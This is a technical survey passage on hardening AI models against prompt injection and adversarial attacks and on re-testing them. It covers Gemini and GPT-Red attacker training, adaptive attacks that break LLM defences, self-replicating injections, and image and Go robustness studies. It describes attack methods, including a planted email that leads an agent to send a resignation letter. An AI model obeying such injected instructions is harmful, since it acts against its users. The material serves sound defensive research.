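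The team used three main methods to find such text. In TAP, a language model proposes variations and drops the unpromising ones. In Actor-Critic, one model writes the attack and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will obey. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps the ones that raise that probability. They optimised each attack on one set of invented conversations and tested it on another. Against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0, at least one method succeeded on over 70% of the test conversations in every setting. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

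For Gemini 2.5, they built a training set in three steps:

1. Generate varied conversations with different tools and different kinds of private information.
2. Use the three methods to find successful attacks, then have a model expand these into many thousands more.
3. Get the right responses from Gemini itself by adding a warning about private information to the prompt, and keep only those in which it did what the user had asked and ignored the attack.

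The third step avoids the need for people to write the answers. It also keeps the answers close to what the model would normally write, so the training is less likely to damage its other abilities. The team fine-tuned Gemini on this set and added some reinforcement learning, then ran fresh attacks against the new model. The email tool was in the training data, but the calendar tool was not. These are the success rates when the attacker wanted a passport number:

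| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points across the six rows. But an attacker would choose the best method, and the highest rate fell by about 46 points for email and only 5 for calendar. The training worked very well against strings of random tokens but much less well against attacks in ordinary language. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than 2.0, which Shi and colleagues think probably made it more likely to follow the attackers' well-written instructions. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of the training from that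 of the upgrade.

A static test alone would have made the adversarial training look much more effective. The team also tested both models on 1,799 prompts that contained attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 and used tools that weren't in the training data. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

The most useful result for a developer may be that, in the calendar scenario, a sentence or two in the prompt lowered TAP's success rate far more than training did. When the team put a warning about private information after the retrieved text, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the trained Gemini 2.5. The warning has a drawback, since users sometimes want an assistant to share private details with someone they trust. But a developer should try it before paying for a training run, and then measure how much the training adds.

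Ordinary performance seems to have stayed strong. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, level with other top models of the time. A hardened model can therefore be competitive, though this comparison doesn't measure whether the training affected its score.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI's older tests had stopped being informative by 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to known prompt injections in connected services such as email was 64.9% for GPT-5.1, 97.1% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for GPT-5.5. A test with a perfect score provides no failures to train on, and human testers couldn't produce new attacks fast enough to supply them.

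Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the attacker that OpenAI built instead. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by playing against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. Each round went roughly as follows:

1. Choose a task, such as answering an email, and a defender to carry it out.
2. Choose where the attack will appear and what it should achieve, such as sending out simulated private data.
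3. Let GPT-Red write an attack, try it on the defender, study the result and revise it.
4. Check that the final attack follows the rules, and give it no reward if it doesn't.
5. Put the attack in place and let the defender continue its task.
6. Reward GPT-Red if it achieved its goal, and reward the defender if it ignored the attack and completed the original task.
7. Update both models.

The rules keep the attacks realistic. In most tasks, GPT-Red may change a single tool response or a few unimportant files, such as a downloaded market report. It can't rewrite the user's instructions or change how the search tool works.

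The defender earns a reward only if it resists the attack and finishes its task. If resisting were enough, it could earn full reward by never opening an email. Both sides can lose a round, for instance if the attack confuses the defender so badly that it neither obeys the attacker nor finishes the task.

Rewards can still be wrong when the instructions are ambiguous. In one of the chat tasks, the system message banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A defender trained on enough cases like this might start refusing to write Chinese, so a developer should read a sample of the attacker's wins before training on them.

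Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments to check which parts of the method helped. For the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its attack after each reply succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. The attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it faced a single defender, but with several defenders it learned to look for each one's weakness, and an attack that beat one often failed on another. Defenders trained against an attacker that was itself still being trained became robust faster, and ended up more robust, than those trained against a fixed attacker, whether or not the fixed attacker could revise its attacks.

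The full run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models. The tasks came from OpenAI's normal training material, including web browsing, email, calendars and coding, with a place for an attack added to each. This is a sensible way to keep up with new products, because every new skill the company trains brings new attack scenarios.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the finished attacker found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human testers. It also got an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. OpenAI keeps the model internal because its skills would be useful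 to criminals.

### Training and testing GPT-5.6

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6, which trained on them along with its normal tasks. To keep some attacks for testing, Wallace and colleagues ran sets of attacks several times against a defender and ranked them by how often they worked. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.

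This split tests the model on attacks harder than any it was trained on. A random split would have put similar attacks in the training and test sets, so a good score might only have shown that the model had memorised its training attacks. Both halves still come from the same attacker, so they may share patterns. For a tougher test, Wallace and colleagues also held back one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and left coding agents out of training altogether.

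The results look inconsistent at first. They are all attack success rates here, so lower is better:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| New indirect injections that GPT-Red wrote for the 2025 contest's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Human-written injections from that contest | 0% |
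| Strengthened versions of known attacks on search and function calls | 9% |
| The strongest GPT-Red attacks, and the datasets and area held back from training | 11% to 50% |

Much of the difference comes from how the attacks were selected. GPT-Red's red-teaming exercise averages over all its attempts, including the failures, while the last row contains attacks that researchers had picked because they worked on another model. If 950 of 1,000 attacks never work and the other 50 work half the time, the average success rate is 2.5%, but a test made from those 50 would give 50%.

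Familiarity matters too. The direct injections resemble GPT-5.6's training, whereas the coding tasks in the last row come from an area where it had not been trained to resist attacks. The type of attack may also make a difference. Many of the direct injections try to make the model break a short, explicit rule in the system message. An indirect injection can pass for ordinary tool output in the middle of a long task, so it is probably harder to recognise.

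The first two rows both include direct injections, and they show that a low average success rate can obscure attacks that work far more often. Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning succeed about 80 times as often as GPT-Red's direct injections overall, so they must be rare or weaker in the larger set. Their success rate is still a large improvement on GPT-5.1, where they worked about 95% of the time.

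Some of the recorded failures may not be real. Wallace and colleagues note that mislabelled or ambiguous cases sometimes prevent any model from getting a perfect score. The contest attacks appeared to succeed once, but a person who checked the result found the grader was wrong.

Which figure to use depends on the decision. The 0.05% is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it trained on. The 4% is a better estimate of how often a skilled attacker who can practise on the model would succeed. At that rate, an attacker who makes 25 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that plans to give the agent an unfamiliar tool should look at the last row, which is closest to its situation. OpenAI's products also have filters and permission checks that none of these tests included, so real attackers should do worse.

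Also, GPT-Red or related models wrote most of the attacks, and a model trained against one attacker can be expected to do well against it. The human-written attacks are independent evidence, but GPT-5.1 had already resisted most of what people tried in that contest.

### What the training left out

GPT-Red has been trained less on attacks in images, attacks that develop over several messages, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. This fits the system card's results, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, did about as well as GPT-5.5 on jailbreaks that adapt during a conversation. A company worried about users seeking weapons advice should therefore not be reassured by the prompt-injection results.

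OpenAI reports that it tested general abilities and over-refusal thoroughly and found normal capabilities unaffected, but its announcement gives no figures. The claim is plausible because the defenders had to finish their tasks to earn a reward. But similar training on IH-Challenge made GPT-5-Mini's conversations worse without changing its science score, so OpenAI's finding depends on what it measured. A customer considering an upgrade should compare the old and new models on its own harmless tasks, especially those where an agent has to act on instructions in a document.

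GPT-Red's own contribution is also difficult to determine. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in training since GPT-5.2, while the announcement says since GPT-5.3. Either way, models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 had already been trained against earlier versions, and each model was also more capable than the last. The clearest evidence for the method comes from the smaller experiment in which only the attacker differed.

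### Retraining when a new attack appears

Developers can use the same approach after release, as OpenAI did with its browser agent, Atlas. A browser agent reads whatever web pages and emails the user's task leads to, and it can click, type and send messages. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that tried each attack in a simulator, studied the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the attack. The attacker found a class of injections that hadn't come up in human testing or outside reports.

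In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and had released it to all Atlas users by late December 2025. It strengthened the safeguards around the model at the same time. The company published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped or which part of it was responsible for any improvement.

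This emergency training is in tension with the way OpenAI tested GPT-5.6. Training on the strongest attacks makes sense when a live weakness needs a quick fix, but a developer who trains on all of them has none left to measure the result. A reasonable compromise is to have the attacker produce many variants of the new attack class, then keep a random sample of them and at least one whole subtype out of training. If the retrained agent resists the variants it was trained on but not the unseen subtype, the developer has only patched some examples.

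New classes of attack keep appearing. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that copy themselves, which it compared to a computer worm. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in simulations copied the attack into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade report, says the company found these attacks in June while training GPT-5.6 and now includes self-copying among the attacker's goals when it trains future models.

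This increases the harm from a single successful attack, because one compromised agent can attack many others. If each infected agent passes the attack to 50 others and 4% of them obey, it infects two more on average and the attack spreads. Cutting the success rate to 1% would lower the average to half an agent, and the attack would die out. Limiting which agents can send messages, as outside commentators recommended to Cross's readers, reduces how many others each infected agent can reach and requires no training.

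### Versions for smaller budgets

Few organisations can afford a run on the scale of GPT-Red, but academic groups are testing cheaper versions of the same idea. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) alternates between searching for attacks that still work and updating a small add-on to the agent's parameters, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole model. It rewards the agent for safety, progress on the user's task and correctly formatted output. Its search favours attacks that the agent notices too late, which is sensible because detecting an attack after sending money, for example, doesn't protect the user. *CoER* (2026) also trains the attacker and defender together, and *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains in a simulated web to avoid attacking real sites.

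A small team can start with an attacker that isn't trained but revises its attacks against the current model, as in IH-Challenge, whose tasks and scoring programs are public. This approach gives up some of the robustness that training against a learning attacker would provide, but the team has only one model to train. The team should add tasks built from its own tools, because the Gemini results show that little protection may carry over to a tool that wasn't in the training data. If the attacker's success rate falls to nearly zero early in training, the team should give the attacker more attempts or a stronger model before concluding that the agent is secure.

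## Testing a hardened model against attackers who adapt

A hardened model has usually trained on the attacks in a static set or on similar ones, so testing it properly requires an attacker who studies the new defence and looks for a way around it. Researchers working on image classifiers learned this after many defences looked strong in their original papers and failed soon afterwards.

### Defences that hid the gradient

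PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient, or slope, of the model's error. A defence can stop them by making the gradient useless without making the model's answers any more stable, so the damaging alterations still exist but these attacks can't find them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers reported robustness to attackers with full access to the model, but seven defences relied on hiding the gradient, the slope an attack follows. Some included a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so the slope changed every time, or ran the picture through such a long calculation that the slope became too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and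 one partly.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, which the adjusted attack cut to 30%. Adversarial training alone, as Mądry and colleagues designed it, kept 47% under the strongest attacks that Athalye and colleagues tried. Adding thermometer encoding made the model less robust because it weakened the attack used in training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

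There was a clue in the original results. Attacks copied over from a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, although attackers with full access to the defended model had only reduced it to 80%. Full access should never be a disadvantage. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack isn't working properly:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
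- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attacker with an unlimited perturbation budget still fails on some pictures.
- Random changes find failures that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Any of these signs is a good reason to distrust a high score, but their absence is only weak evidence that the score is right. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the list of signs as a conclusive test, even though some defences hide their gradients without showing all the signs.

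By 2020 the designers of nearly every new defence were testing it with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 such defences and got past all of them with well-known techniques. Many of the designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have worked on all 13. A paper's claim to have used adaptive attacks is therefore not very reassuring. It is more useful to know which attacks the testers designed for that defence, and which of them failed.

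### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in language models in October 2025. They tested 12 defences against four kinds of attacker: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and people. For each defence, they picked the attacker they thought most likely to beat it, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

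The defences that relied on training did very badly against adaptive attacks. AgentDojo's static attacks reportedly succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, but automated search succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat circuit breakers on 100% of HarmBench requests and beat StruQ in every case tried.

Most of the other defences were instructions or filters placed around an existing model. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80 AgentDojo cases. The last column comes from the benchmark's full set of user tasks.

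| Defence | Static attack succeeds | Automated search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks out text in the prompt) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
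| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both have perfect scores on the static attack, but the search beat them in most cases. PIGuard resisted it best, but also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work will stop some attacks by accident, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the protection would remain if the filter were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

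A static test can also overstate the robustness of a model with no added defence. GPT-5 Mini on its own resisted every static attack, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Adding spotlighting reduced this to 47%, so Nasr and colleagues may go too far in concluding that such prompts add no robustness at all. But the search's results vary a lot from run to run, so a single run isn't enough to settle the question.

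The human test was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one of these, while the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

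The search was therefore about as good as a strong individual attacker but clearly worse than a crowd, and a company with a public product should expect a crowd to attack it. GPT-Red has since found working attacks in many more scenarios than human testers did in a different contest, so the advantage humans had in 2025 may already have shrunk.

### Whether a defence can fail and how often it will

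Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that if a defence fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary chips, it isn't secure the way good encryption is. This is a fair test of a paper that reports almost no successful attacks. But a developer also needs to know how much effort an attack takes, and a 96% success rate with that much computing power doesn't show how often real attackers will succeed.

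Hardening can increase the effort an attack takes even when most attacks still succeed. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to produce Meta SecAlign lowered the search's success rate only from 100% to 96%, but the median number of queries before the first success, among successful cases, rose from 14 to 37. If a provider suspended accounts after 20 attempts, the search would still beat the original model in more than half of cases, but the hardened one in fewer than half. This benefit would disappear if the attacker could practise on a private copy and send only the finished attack, which is easy with an open-weight model.

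Most individual submissions in the contest failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, 11.1% succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Against GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%. These figures are too noisy for ranking defences because they combine submissions from experts, beginners and people who sent the same text repeatedly. On one model, the success rate more than doubled when PromptGuard was added, which probably has more to do with who took part, or how much they had practised, than with the filter.

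### Whether keeping the attack in the loop is enough

Nasr and colleagues explain the failures of the trained defences by analogy with image classifiers. They argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, but that running the attack inside the training loop can produce real robustness, at least to the kinds of attack used in training. Their results support the first claim but hardly test the second, and one of the 12 defences is some evidence against it. Data Sentinel's designers used a min-max objective to make the detector sensitive to adaptive attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker still got past it.

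Later work strengthens the case against relying on fixed attacks. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks to make the planted instructions less conspicuous, without changing the attacker's goal or the position of the text. Meta SecAlign failed on 3 of the originals and 10 of the rewrites, while TSGuard, a guard model, failed on 4 and 26. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker that could only send queries and read the answers, and found that leading prompt-injection defences were still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks.

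*CoER* is a more direct test of the whole explanation, because it compares training methods on the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B. These are average attack success rates:

| Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks | 5.0% | 31.0% |
| Attacker and defender trained together | 4.4% | 25.8% |
| The same, followed by training on demonstrations | 0.4% | 0.2% |

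Training on fixed attacks cut the success of fixed attacks by more than 60% but the success of adaptive attacks by only a quarter, as Nasr and colleagues would predict. But including the attack in the training loop helped by only another 5 points. Most of the improvement came from the last stage, when the model learned from examples of stronger models resisting the trained attackers while still finishing their tasks.

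In a separate comparison that helps explain the last stage, adaptive attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time when the original model learned from demonstrations recorded under fixed attacks. Recording the demonstrations under the trained attackers instead reduced this to 6.0%, and also starting from the jointly trained model reduced it to 0.25%. The loop seems to be valuable partly because it produces harder situations for the model to learn from.

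The finished model also did well against an attacker trained further against it, whose success rate peaked at 0.59%. But that attacker was built on the same base model as the defender. On AgentLAB, another benchmark, GPT-5.4 wrote the adaptive attacks and succeeded 14.1% of the time. The rate had been 15.8% before the demonstration stage, so that stage made little difference to GPT-5.4's success, though it had almost eliminated the first attacker's. The tasks also differed, so the change of attacker may not fully explain the gap. Still, a developer who had tested only with the first attacker would have been far too confident in the model's robustness. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved" even with GPT-Red.

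### Go programs that lost to new opponents

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by exploiting its misjudgement of stones arranged in a ring. The attacker won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo, although it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned to use the trick without a computer's help. KataGo has this weakness even though robustness should be easier to achieve in Go, where the number of legal moves is limited, the winner is always clear, and the best programs play far better than any human.

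KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the hardened program never lost to the original attacker. They then trained new attackers against it and two defended programs of their own. Search here is roughly the number of positions the defended program examines before each move, and about 64 is enough for superhuman play.

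| Defended program | Search | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91%, with a different trick |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program trained through nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, facing the ninth round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different kind of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

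Patching did little to protect the May 2024 version. In February, the developer had added positions from both attackers that beat the December version. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a larger ring to win more than half its games against the May version.

The nine-round program is the most relevant to the argument about training because, in each round, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker against the current version and then trained the program to resist it. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions won 81% of its games, and its training used less than 5% as much computation as the program's.

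Letting the program examine more positions per move helped against that attacker, whose win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 positions. But the ninth round's attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. A developer who tested with only one of these attackers could have wrongly concluded that extra computation is a sufficient defence.

Nearly all the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. People find them about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn each variation separately. Nine rounds may have provided too few variations, especially as each attacker developed from the previous one. An image classifier, by contrast, faces new attacks in every batch. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but finding attacks was already the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computation as the defence.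 An email assistant has to cope with a far wider range of attacks than a Go program, so a developer shouldn't assume that a few rounds of attack and retraining will cover them.

### Planting weak points in the training data

A proposal from November 2026 looks for the worst case in another way. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant deliberately mislabelled pictures, which they call canaries, in an image classifier's training data. The audit works like this:

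1. Use an ordinary trained model to find training pictures that a small alteration should be able to push into another class.
2. Replace each picture's label with the wrong class that the model considers most likely.
3. Carry out adversarial training as usual.
4. Keep the canaries for which the new model gives the planted label.
5. Attack each of them within the perturbation budget, trying to make the model give the original label again.

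With canaries making up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the results for three training methods were:

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success rate | Canaries restored to their original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Mądry and colleagues | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The gap between the last two columns is only partly convincing as evidence of weaknesses that standard tests miss, which is how Jung and Szyller interpret it. The attacker here pushes the model from a wrong answer back to the right one, the reverse of an ordinary attack. If a picture of a cat carries the label "dog", most of what the model has learned about cats helps the attacker. Easy recovery could even mean that the model resists bad labels, which is a good property.

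Their own control experiment suggests that this matters. For TRADES, when they chose the pictures at random but still used the most likely wrong label, the attack restored 53.9% of the learned canaries, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 39.2%. Choosing vulnerable pictures raised the figure to 64.3%. More than half of the gap between 39.2% and 64.3% was therefore present without any search for vulnerable pictures. However, the random figure rests on far fewer canaries, because the model learned only 23% of the randomly chosen ones.

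The audit is more promising as a way to compare training methods, since these three have almost the same robust accuracy but differ greatly in recovery. It isn't yet clear which method that difference favours. The audit also requires a separate training run with false labels, so it tests the training method rather than the model a company is about to release. Jung and Szyller tried it only on image classifiers.

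They also applied it to two certified defences, which calculate a radius within which no alteration can change the answer. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius. But for randomised smoothing, one of the two, the average radius was 0.06 for canaries and 0.45 for ordinary pictures. A developer who relies on certificates should look at the smallest radii as well as the average.

### A re-test protocol

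A developer can use these lessons to check a hardened model before release:

1. Freeze the whole system, including its filters and instructions. Write down the threat model, the attackers' budget and the result that would count as a pass.
2. Run fresh attackers against the old system and the new one. Let them adapt to each separately, because attacks carried over from the old system are a static set.
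3. Include at least one family of attacks that the developer kept out of training, and at least one attacker built on a different model from the training attacker.
4. Ask several skilled people to break the new system. Tell them how the defence works and record every attempt.
5. Run ordinary tasks on both systems, along with harmless requests that resemble attacks.
6. Have people read the apparent successes and a sample of the failures before anyone calculates a score.

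The attack budget should be the same for both systems and should match what a plausible attacker could use. Dividing the budget among several independent runs helps. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so four runs of 200 queries may well find more attacks than a single run of 800.

If attacks almost never succeed, the developer should check that the attacker is working properly. Yin and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning did poorly against strong defences because nearly every attempt failed, leaving the attacker too few successes to learn from. A competent attacker should easily beat the unprotected model, and it should do at least as well when given more queries or more information about the defence. If extra information makes it less successful, the developer needs to fix the attack before relying on the score,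 as when a defence hides its gradients.

As in the stricter measure for jailbreak tactics, each case should count as broken if any attacker breaks it. Suppose three attackers each break 20 of 100 cases. The result is 20% if they all break the same 20, and 60% if there is no overlap. Reporting only the best attacker would give 20% either way. In one test, four older attackers each had two attempts at the finished *CoER* model, and the share of cases broken rose from 0.25% after the first attempt to 4.97% after all eight.

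The developer should also report how much the attacks cost. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the average effort spent on each case divided by the success rate, and compares it with the cost for the undefended model. The same calculation works for prompt injection. Suppose attackers get up to 200 attempts at each of 100 tasks and stop when they succeed:

| System | Tasks broken | Average attempts per task | Attempts per success |
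|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 90% | 40 | 44 |
| After hardening | 30% | 160 | 533 |

After hardening, attackers need 12 times as many attempts per success. That might be enough to protect a service where each attempt carries a risk of suspension, but not one whose attackers can practise in private. The ratio depends on the limit of 200 attempts, because every unbroken task adds all 200 to the total. Developers therefore can't compare it with results from a test that used a different limit.

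The developer should check ordinary performance as part of the same decision. For agents, a measure like AgentDojo's utility under attack combines task performance with resistance to attacks. In the *CoER* tests, such a measure rose from 39.6% to 76.2%, so the model hadn't become safer just by giving up on tasks. The developer should still test ordinary tasks separately, because most users never encounter an attack.

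If the system fails and the developer trains on the attacks that worked, those attacks belong in the regression suite from then on. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning. Once the developer changes the defence in response to the result, the new version needs to be tested by attackers who have adapted to it.

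## How far benchmark gains carry over to other threats and real use

A model that passes a re-test has become harder to break with the attacks and inputs in that test, but the gain may not carry over to other kinds of attack or to inputs unlike the test data. Even if it does, the finished product may suffer just as many successful attacks as before.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing different models rather than testing one model before and after a change. Suppose classifiers with higher robust accuracy also do better on foggy pictures. This may be because their developers used more training data, which helps with both, so a developer who raises robust accuracy in some other way might see no improvement on foggy pictures. A correlation like this is good enough for choosing among existing models, but predicting what hardening will do requires changing a model and testing it again.

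### The same attack on different pictures

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust image classifiers. They first kept the attack the same and changed the pictures in 23 ways, using eight other picture collections and 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and heavy compression. They then went back to the original pictures and tried six attacks that the models had not trained against. These are some of the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

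| Model | Original pictures and attack | Changed pictures | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| HE (2020) | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| HAT (2022) | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% |
| AS (2023), which combines two networks | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Wang and colleagues' largest model (2023) | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |

For most changes to the pictures, a model's original score predicted its new score well, with a straight line accounting for over 90% of the variation between models (an R² above 0.9). The fit was worse for noise, fog, changes in contrast and two of the picture collections. In these cases it worsened further when Li and colleagues left out the weaker models, so the exceptions are mostly among the models a developer would most want to use. HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the pictures contained one common kind of noise, compared with an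 average loss of 9.

Robust accuracy on changed pictures rises in a straight line with robust accuracy on the original test, so the rate at which gains carry over stays the same as scores rise. A gain of 18.1 points on the original test came with a gain of 12.8 points on changed pictures, or about 0.7 points for each point gained on the original test. Li and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they describe the returns from higher robust accuracy as diminishing because the best models lose the most points when conditions change. Wang and colleagues' model kept 63% of its robust accuracy on the changed pictures, and TRADES kept 60%.

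Robust accuracy on changed pictures still rises too slowly as the score on the original test improves. If the linear trend continued to a perfect score on the original test, robust accuracy on changed pictures would be only 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. These limits extrapolate far beyond any existing model and assume that training methods stay much the same. For ImageNet pictures in fog, a ten-point gain on the original test adds only about one point.

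A developer can check this on its own pictures, possibly without labelling them first. Li and colleagues found that two models' rate of agreement on attacked pictures from the original test predicted their rate of agreement on changed pictures, with an R² of 0.99 for one new collection and 0.95 for one kind of noise. Earlier researchers had used the same pattern to estimate ordinary accuracy without labels.

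### Unfamiliar attacks on the same pictures

Robust accuracy carries over well to attacks that resemble the one used in training. When the attacker had a larger budget, or the size of a change was measured differently, R² was above 0.7 in every setting. But R² was close to zero for two attacks on the CIFAR-10 models. One limits how different the altered picture looks, according to a learned similarity measure, and the other moves parts of the picture slightly without changing their colours. A higher RobustBench score is therefore almost no evidence of resistance to either.

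HE is the most striking exception in the table. It ranked 70th on the original test but third when Li and colleagues included changed pictures and unfamiliar attacks in the average. Its 46.2% may reflect real robustness, but a defence that hides its gradient could produce the same pattern, so a developer should test it with adaptive attacks before relying on that figure.

Li and colleagues also compared training methods on the same network design, which is closer to an experiment. With ordinary PGD training, a small network had 49.4% robust accuracy on the original test and 19.1% against the four attacks least like the training attack. VR, a method designed for unforeseen attacks, raised accuracy against those four attacks to 24.8% and left robust accuracy on the original test almost unchanged at 48.9%, but it cut clean accuracy from 83.4% to 72.9%. On a larger network, combining VR with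 training on changes that look small to people gave 55.0% accuracy against the four attacks but only 29.4% robust accuracy on the original test. Two of the four attacks use a measure of visual difference similar to the one used in that training, so they weren't entirely new to the model.

### Robustness to noise and robustness to the world

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses new, unaltered photographs to examine whether models that cope well with artificial changes, such as added noise, also cope well with natural ones, such as different lighting or unusual backgrounds.

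More accurate models tend to do better on any set of photographs, so a raw comparison would give robustness methods credit for ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore defined

$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{accuracy on new pictures}-\beta(\text{accuracy on original pictures}),$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy on new pictures that standard models with the same original accuracy usually reach. If standard models with 80% accuracy usually get 68% on the new pictures and a hardened model with 80% gets 70%, its effective robustness is 2 points.

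Across 204 ImageNet classifiers, robustness to artificial changes was only weakly related to robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to match the original test, had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks. Training on much more data was the main thing that helped, but not reliably. One network trained on 11,000 kinds of object gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, while another trained on 300 million pictures lost 0.2.

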